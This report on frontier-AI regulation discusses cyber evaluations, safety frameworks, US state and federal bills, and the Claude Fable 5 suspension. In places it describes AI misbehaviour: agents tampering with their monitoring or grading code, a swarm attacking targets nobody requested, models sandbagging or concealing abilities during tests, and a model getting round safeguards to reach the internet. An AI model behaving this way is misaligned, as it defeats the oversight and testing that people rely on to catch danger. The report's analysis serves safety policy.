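# Do constraints on training, testing and releasing frontier AI reduce catastrophic risk?

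## Which AI systems are meant, and what is constrained at each stage

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models. The same model may draft a letter, write software or search a computer network for weaknesses. Some of these abilities could help cause catastrophic harm, meaning mass deaths, very large economic damage, or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Developers and governments have therefore begun to limit how companies train and test frontier models and who they release them to.

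People disagree about whether such limits reduce the risk. Some hold that binding limits, like those on aircraft and medicines, would make the risk small. Others think limits of this kind are far too weak for the systems now expected. Still others would rather put effort into defending society than into restricting models. They all argue about the same class of systems and a fairly short list of measures.

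### From answering to acting

A language model takes in text and produces more text. In a chatbot, a person asks a question, the model answers, and any effect on the world comes from what the person does next. An agent is the same sort of model run in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model reads that output and writes the next command. The loop may repeat thousands of times over several hours without anyone monitoring it.

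Someone who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot still needs the skill and patience to carry it out. An agent does the work itself, and its owner can run many copies at once. Its mistakes also take effect before anyone reviews them. Refusal, the usual safeguard on a chatbot, protects less with agents, because a long attack can be split into small steps, many of which look like ordinary system administration.

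The best measured example comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes tests on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the Institute estimates that it would take humans 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps over all ten, while the next best model averaged 16. The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished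 before.

Small error rates matter a great deal in a chain this long. If each of the 32 steps succeeded independently with probability *p*, the whole attack would succeed with probability *p*³². Cutting the failure rate per step from about 3.7 to 1.6 per cent would then raise the success rate from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. This is only a rough model, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can try again after a failure, but it explains why long attacks can quickly become feasible.

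However, with only ten attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in favour of the newer version nearly one time in five, even if the two versions were equally able. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement the more likely explanation. If so, a test result applies only to the version tested, and a developer can improve on that version without announcing a new product.

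The simulated network was also unlike that of a well-run company. It had no active defenders, the agent was not penalised for setting off alarms, and the AI Security Institute had told the agent to attack and given it a foothold inside. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody has gained access to them, but that its performance against strong defences is still unknown. The trend over time is clearer than any single score. The Institute estimates how long a cyber task can be, measured by the time a human expert would need, for the best models to complete it 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted, though the Institute cautions that its test suite has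 only six tasks of the longest kind and that the newest models are at the limit of what the suite can measure.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person does on purpose with the help of a model. Suppose a criminal group buys a stolen password for a water utility's network and has an AI agent carry out the rest of the attack. The Institute simulated roughly this situation. The group then does the same at several hundred utilities and hospitals in one night, which it could never have hired enough skilled people to do. Each intrusion alone would be a familiar crime, but together they could cut off water and emergency care across a region. The key measure here is uplift, meaning how much the model raises the group's chance of success compared with the tools it already had.

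Loss of control means that a model acts against its developers' intentions in ways that they cannot correct in time. It can happen without anyone intending harm. Suppose a developer uses an agent to help build its next model and lets it change code on the company's servers. Training has rewarded the agent for high test scores, and it finds a way to raise them by altering the program that monitors its work. If the staff notice, they can fix the problem. But if the agent works faster than they can read its logs, and the next model acquires the same tendency, they may find out too late to correct it. Agents have already caused trouble on a far smaller scale. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) mentions OpenAI's account of how autonomous agents coordinated during an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

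A filter that blocks the criminal group's requests does not restrain an AI agent running on the developer's own servers, so a limit has to fit the way harm could occur. Developers can apply limits at quite different stages of a model's development and use.

### Limits at each stage

| Stage | Object of the limit | What the limit consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data | The developer leaves out texts that teach dangerous skills, such as ways to make a pathogen spread more easily. |
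| Training | Compute | A rule caps the computing power of a training run, or attaches duties to runs above a given size. |
| Training | Objectives | The developer chooses what training rewards, including refusal of harmful requests. |
| Training | Security of the weights | Access controls protect the model's parameters, or weights, from theft. |
| Testing | Dangerous capabilities | Evaluators measure the most that the model can do, often with its refusals removed. |
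| Testing | Behaviour | Evaluators look at what the model tends to do, for example whether it cheats or conceals its actions. |
| Testing | Strength of safeguards | Testers play the attacker and try to get past refusals and filters. |
| Deployment | Internal use | The developer restricts what the model may reach on the company's own systems. |
| Deployment | Staged release | Selected users receive the model first, and the public later or never. |
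| Deployment | Filters | A separate program screens requests and answers and blocks some of them. |
| Deployment | Monitoring | The developer searches records of use for signs of an attack and closes accounts. |
| Deployment | Withdrawal | The developer takes the model out of service. |

Limits on training have the widest reach, because a skill that a model never acquired is missing from every copy, including stolen ones. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy run elsewhere. The developer also cannot monitor an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on other people's machines, and cannot take it back. But limits on training block useful work as well as misuse. For example, a model that knows nothing about software vulnerabilities can't help the people who repair them.

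Internal use does not fit neatly into the stages of training, testing and release. It starts before public release, and sometimes before testing is complete. A rule that takes effect only at release therefore does not cover it, including the loss-of-control case above, which happens entirely inside the company.

These measures may lower risk in different ways. Some prevent harm, such as when a filter blocks a request or an access control keeps an agent away from the monitoring code. Evaluations and incident reports only reveal danger, so they help only if somebody changes course because of what they show. They can also miss the danger. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in which over 100 experts survey the research, warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

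Finally, staged release gains time. The AI Security Institute expects that access to abilities that developers now control may spread, and describes a "critical window to build resilience". Whether a delay of some months lowers the risk or only postpones it depends on what other people do in that time, especially whether they find and fix the weaknesses that an attacker with the same model would use. Evidence for one kind of effect is therefore poor evidence for another. For example, a developer can test a model very well and still rely on filters that any determined user can get round.

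### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework's core rule is that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called the capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further.

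Anthropic applied the rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, a model crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical education make and use such a weapon. In one of the tests the company ran before release, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model and others with only the internet, and experts graded the plans. The tests did not establish that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic could not rule it out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model, so it decided to treat Opus 4 as though it had crossed.

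Anthropic then took two sets of measures before putting the model on sale. For deployment, it added filters that screen requests and answers in real time for a narrow class of weapons-related content. For security, it tightened protection of the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so that copying out such a large file would take a long time. According to Bengio and colleagues, several other developers also released new models with additional safeguards that year because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

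Uncertainty about the capability therefore triggered the response. This is a cautious way to read a threshold, because dangerous abilities are hard to measure and a company that waited for proof would often act too late. It also leaves a great deal to the company's own judgement, since the company writes the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, decides what they rule out, and can amend the policy. How well developers keep to their frameworks under competitive pressure is a separate question from who can legally compel them to do so.

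### Voluntary and binding rules in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. However, a developer does not need the Commission's approval before putting a model on the European market.

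The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and states have acted in the meantime, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, December 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier models, was still being revised in November.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state, and not punish employees who raise concerns. A company that violates its own framework therefore breaks the law, though it still chooses most of what the framework contains. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers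 amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law, after California and New York, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it too takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind any developer. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), singles out the duty to retain an independent third party every year to check compliance, which neither California nor New York imposes. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) reports that these audits begin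 on 1 January 2028. It also reports that developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, and that penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

The state laws work almost wholly by revealing danger. None of them makes a release wait for an official's consent.

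Federal policy on frontier models relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may select those partners together with the government. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. It builds on voluntary agreements, cited in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI innovation and security executive order* (2026), under which a federal body, the Center for AI Standards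 and Innovation, already tests models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

The 30 days serve mainly to gain time, some of which the order puts to use by having the Treasury form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. But if the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, 30 days is only about a fifth of one doubling. Outsiders cannot easily judge how the scheme works in practice. Nolan reported that officials met the leading companies at the White House in early August to clear up confusion about it, but kept the rulebook private, which displeased smaller developers. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the rulebook.

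On 29 September the president and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended access to computer systems. An internal team and then an external auditor check that the company's internal controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings. The accord therefore covers training and internal use, unlike most rules about release. But it doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so one company's audit could be much stricter than another's.

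Most of this is still to come. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the White House announced after meeting Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December: an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards and a first board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. There is no penalty for missing them. The accord may still acquire some legal weight because, as Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) points out, voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

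## The case for compulsory testing and power to block a model

No American AI law in force lets an official block a model because it did badly in testing. Several members of Congress want to change that, as does Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a company such a law would bind. He argued for compulsory testing and a power to block models in three essays published between June and November 2026.

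### Amodei's argument

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ..." and on the societies that govern it. He rejects the view that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster that we can only accept or refuse. Whether a criminal can use a model for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see what the model is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei says the risks will never reach zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

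It is hard to deny that a developer's choices change the risk, but it is a much bolder claim that good choices could make it very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts the bolder claim without arguing for it. A law could be justified without that claim, since a rule that only halved the chance of catastrophe would still be worth a great deal. But Amodei's case against a pause in AI development relies partly on it, because one of his reasons is that companies can build AI safely.

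Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports Amodei's conclusion that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Amodei also believes in an opposite force, which he calls a race to the top. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then tend to become more interested in the practice, but a company can still ignore this pressure.

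The least careful company can account for most of the risk, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that five developers each run a separate 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If four of them cut their own chance to 0.1 per cent and the fifth does nothing, the total falls to 5.4 per cent, nearly all of it due to the fifth. If a law makes the fifth match the others, the total falls to 0.5 per cent. Voluntary restraint removes most of the risk in this example, but the further tenfold reduction depends on the company that won't volunteer. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argues from experience instead, saying in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves and failed.

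Amodei did not always want binding rules. He writes in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law written then might have demanded pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, but a technology's effects often become clear only when it is too late to manage them easily, which is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 to produce evidence that could guide stricter rules later.

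Amodei now thinks the time for stricter rules has come. In June his main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks. By September he could also cite the incident at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm that is more capable but no better behaved could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

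AI models have so far shown dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, but catastrophe remains a forecast. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents recently disclosed by leading AI companies caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The evidence is strong for cyberattacks but weaker for biological risks, which Amodei said in June "may soon follow". Still, a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe is of little use if Congress waits for one before starting to write it.

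### Five principles for a law

Anthropic's June proposal was fairly narrow. According to Quartz (2026), it applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Third parties would test these models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei's five principles from November also cover the earlier stages of training and internal use.

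Under the principle of risk assessment, a company would examine each new frontier model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend), monitoring and security at the start of training, at the start of internal use and before release. The company would also have to report serious incidents. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate one, its Responsible Scaling Policy.

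Under the principle of testing and auditing, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, internal use or even training, though Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that they would have to follow a clear procedure.

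A test examines a model at one moment, but embedded evaluators would work inside the company all the time, with access much like an employee's, as bank supervisors already do. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that these evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic promised to admit them without waiting for a law. According to Mowshowitz, the companies have since stopped short of full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. Because the access is voluntary, companies decide how much to withhold, but a legal duty could set limits.

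The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if a qualified agency said so, before using a much more capable model to develop the next generation. It could still use the model for safety work during that time.

Finally, pacing would let regulators block the training or deployment of a model that passed a set level of capability unless its safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He suggests that a body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation should set the levels, but he proposes no values. The most ambitious of the principles is therefore undefined, since the levels could be high enough to constrain no company or low enough to amount to the pause that he rejects.

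He adds that following these rules should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness, and that states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A month earlier, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to the Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the bill would allow a model to be blocked only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control.

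Even then the government could not simply issue an order. Outside evaluators would report an imminent risk to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, and the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The bill would bar every other department and agency from doing so, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

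Under the draft bill, the government would have to show that a disaster was "imminent", which is a demanding standard. Anthropic, by contrast, added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on the basis of doubt alone. Even a capability test showing that a model gives a novice real help with a weapon wouldn't show that some novice was about to use that help. A judge who read "imminent" strictly might not find the standard met until an attack was under way.

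People who work on AI safety heavily criticized the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, but would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The department could also never set standards for what counts as a safe model, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's own argument that rules should follow the evidence as it comes in.

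The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise this part, and Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard. His five principles would therefore give the government more power to block models than his company's draft, and leave states more room to add their own rules.

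### Who tests, who decides and what they can block

In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on Finra, the private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. As TechCentral describes the plan, AI companies would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyber and biological abilities and of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, any model, American or foreign, would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly backed the proposal. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, was more sceptical, noting that comparable international bodies in finance succeeded because breaking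 their rules carried real penalties.

Hassabis's two stages resemble Amodei's move from disclosure to binding rules. Two stages make sense because a law shouldn't require a model to pass a test that nobody trusts yet. But Hassabis names no date for the second stage, and a company that expected its model to fail would have an incentive to argue that the tests weren't ready.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make testing compulsory from the start. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would forbid developers to deploy such systems without taking part. The two senators were still pressing for a vote a year later, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).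 A threshold in operations lets a company know before training whether the law will apply. However, it measures the computation used to train a model and not what the model can do, so a developer that learned to train more efficiently could build an equally dangerous system and stay below the threshold.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that AI systems should undergo a safety review before wide release, as new drugs do. He also wanted an agency that could recall them after release. Whether a system needed review would depend on how many people it would reach. That criterion suits harms to users, but it would never require review of a model that a company kept for its own research.

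Since November the proposals in Congress have become more forceful. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act, whose original version would have overridden many state rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three bills would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

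MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. SAFE, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest, would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government standards. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research. Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. At the AI Security Institute's February rate, the length of cyber task that models can complete would grow about fourteenfold in that time.

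Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the government intervene on the basis of incidents instead of tests. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in July with Nathaniel Moran. The Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident, and defying an emergency order would bring fines of $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But the bill covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might not cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, because that breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

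| Proposal | Who tests | Who decides | What they can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | A government agency or licensed third parties | The authorities, under a clear procedure | Training, internal use and release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A federal judge, if the Department of Commerce asks | Release or use that poses an imminent risk |
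| Hassabis | A standards body funded by the industry | The same body, once passing becomes compulsory | Release in the United States |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | The Department of Energy | The statute itself, which requires participation | Release by a developer that does not take part |
| Marcus | Reviewers like those for new drugs | A government agency | Wide release, with a power of recall |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
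| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A new regulator in the Department of Commerce | Any release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | A new regulator in the Department of Commerce | Deployment of dangerous models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody, since it relies on incident reports | The Department of Homeland Security | Continued operation after an incident |

The bills' prospects are uncertain. The main hearings in early December were about Nvidia's chips and its chief executive, not model testing. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House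 and 11 in the Senate. Maloy is so far the only Republican backing any of the three new bills. But WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told the Associated Press he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American government has already taken a frontier model off the market without a law designed for that purpose. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and researchers at Amazon soon bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. TechCentral reports that, according to Anthropic, they simply asked the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Days after the launch, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed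 both models under export controls.

Export controls restrict what may go abroad, and the government had built the system around physical goods, but Anthropic was offering a service over the internet. LawAI argues that, in practice, the order forced Anthropic to withdraw public access altogether. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide on 12 June. It disputed that the flaw was serious, and showed that less capable models from its rivals could do the same. It then negotiated with the government, and said there were no rules, protocol or playbook for doing so. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

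It's hard to say whether the suspension made anyone safer. If rival models could do the same work, an attacker lost very little. LawAI leaves open whether the order was wise, since that depends on whose account of the vulnerability one believes. A test agreed in advance, with a published standard for passing, would have produced a result both sides could check. LawAI calls the episode a "de facto licensing regime" and concludes that Congress urgently needs to pass a proper framework.

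### The danger of arbitrary use

Others drew the opposite lesson. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the government could now use such orders against any company that became "inconvenient". EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that this administration has repeatedly singled out Anthropic. EFF says that after Anthropic refused to let the government use its models to kill people autonomously or spy on Americans, the government declared the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred agencies and contractors from dealing with it. A court suspended those sanctions with a preliminary injunction. If officials already treat one AI company this way, a law that let them block models might give them a more effective way to punish companies.

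Amodei responds by defining the power narrowly. His June essay proposed letting the government block a model only for one of the four listed dangers and only in light of an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. An official who disliked a company would then need an independent finding against its model, which is much harder to get than a signature on an export order. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also promise due process (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

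This is a good reply to those who fear a new power, because the old one exists whether or not Congress passes a bill. But a careful procedure restrains officials only if they have to follow it. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's standards body would leave the government's export-control powers in place, so a determined administration could act outside the body's rules. Anthropic's draft bill addresses this by barring all other agencies from suspending a model. SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER would all put the new regulator in the Department of Commerce, whose secretary issued the Fable 5 order.

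Protection against arbitrary orders may also leave a model in use while a court hears the case. Judges in other fields often deal with this through temporary orders, which take effect at once and lapse unless the side that wants them justifies an extension. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power, which its sponsors describe as targeted at serious and immediate danger, could work in the same way. A company would then lose some weeks of sales if the order was mistaken, as Anthropic did in June, but many people could die if a dangerous model were mistakenly left in use.

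## The case that testing and safeguards are not enough

The power to block dangerous models helps only if someone can identify them. Some critics doubt that anyone can, at least for systems more capable than people. They accept that testing and safeguards prevent some harm today, but think they leave most of the catastrophic risk in place. A passed test could even increase the risk by leading a company or regulator to go ahead with a model they would otherwise have held back.

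### What company frameworks leave out

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines the safety frameworks of five companies: OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (all February 2025, xAI's in draft), and Anthropic (March 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people, published the paper, but the three writers do not claim to speak for all of MIRI.

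They object mainly that the companies identify particular risks without estimating the total risk. The companies do not say how likely it is that they failed to foresee a danger, that their tests missed an ability, or that a safeguard will fail. None of the five frameworks states how much risk the company would accept after taking all its precautions.

Anthropic, for example, wrote that it did not yet understand the dangers of highly persuasive AI well enough to make commitments about them. In the same policy, it promised a compelling case that any danger it was not evaluating posed no substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that not understanding a danger is no reason to assume it is small. Anthropic could fairly have left persuasion out of its commitments if it had shown that the risk was below a stated figure.

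Engineers in older industries assume that they have missed something. In the oil industry, investigators use accidents and near misses to find hazards that the organisation had never recorded, and managers must then plan for them or formally accept them. NASA often publishes its estimate of the chance of a catastrophic failure, along with the level of risk at which it would stop. An AI company has no record of past catastrophes, so its estimate would be little more than an informed guess. Collman and colleagues accept this but argue that a guess with wide margins would honestly reflect what the company knows. Outsiders could also dispute it. If a company put the risk at 2 per cent a year, they could ask why it was not 10 per cent, and whether 2 per cent was acceptable.

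AI also poses a problem that those industries don't have, because a capable model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Collman and colleagues note that researchers who found a worrying behaviour in a model have sometimes also found signs that the model was concealing it. Tests may therefore be able to detect a given ability for only a short period, or not at all.

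Concealment can make a passed test much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model has a dangerous ability. Its test detects the ability 80 per cent of the time when it is present and never gives a false positive. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 5 per cent. But if the model can conceal the ability in half the cases that the test would have caught, a pass lowers the chance only to about 13 per cent. A developer that does not suspect concealment will believe the 5 per cent figure, because a pass looks the same either way.

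Collman and colleagues also warn that protecting 99 per cent of a computer system may still stop only 1 per cent of attacks. Accidents happen more or less at random, so closing off 99 of 100 routes to an accident prevents nearly all of them, but an attacker keeps trying until he finds the hundredth. How far this applies to AI depends on whether anything is searching for the gaps. Partial safeguards help a great deal if a model merely makes mistakes, but they may help much less if training has rewarded it for finding loopholes.

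These criticisms concern documents that are now at least 20 months old, and developers have since addressed some of them in practice. Anthropic took precautions with Claude Opus 4 because its tests were inconclusive, rather than treating a good result as proof. Mowshowitz values the risk reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and occasionally Google have published, partly because they often embarrass the company. Collman and colleagues also complained that Anthropic had no standards for training itself, and that it had deleted an earlier promise to plan its finances for a pause. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has now put off training its next model until at least January for safety and security reasons. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet.

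But a company can pause once without promising to do so again. The demand for an estimate of total risk also seems unmet. Mowshowitz, responding to Amodei's November essay, was still asking for "a much better safety case", meaning an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

### Limits on computing power

If tests cannot reliably reveal a dangerous ability, one answer is not to build systems likely to have it. A safety framework calls for safeguards once a more capable model exists, whereas a capability limit prohibits the developer from building that model, either permanently or until the developer meets some condition. Officials may not learn what a model can do until it exists, so the limit must be based on a quantity they can measure before then.

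Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes using computing power to restrict AI development. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he calls for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in almost everything. He would also deter companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that is highly capable, autonomous and general. He thinks systems that lack one of these properties are easier to manage, such as a self-driving car, which is autonomous but can do only one thing.

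Governments would need to know how many operations went into training and running each model, and how many it performs per second. Developers would report both figures for any model above 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ per second. The hard caps would start at 10²⁷ in total, ten times the level at which California's strictest duties begin, and 10²⁰ per second. Without the cap on speed, a company could get far more out of a permitted model by running it faster or linking many copies. Developers would at first submit quarterly estimates, and would eventually attach cryptographic proofs of these figures to everything a model produces.

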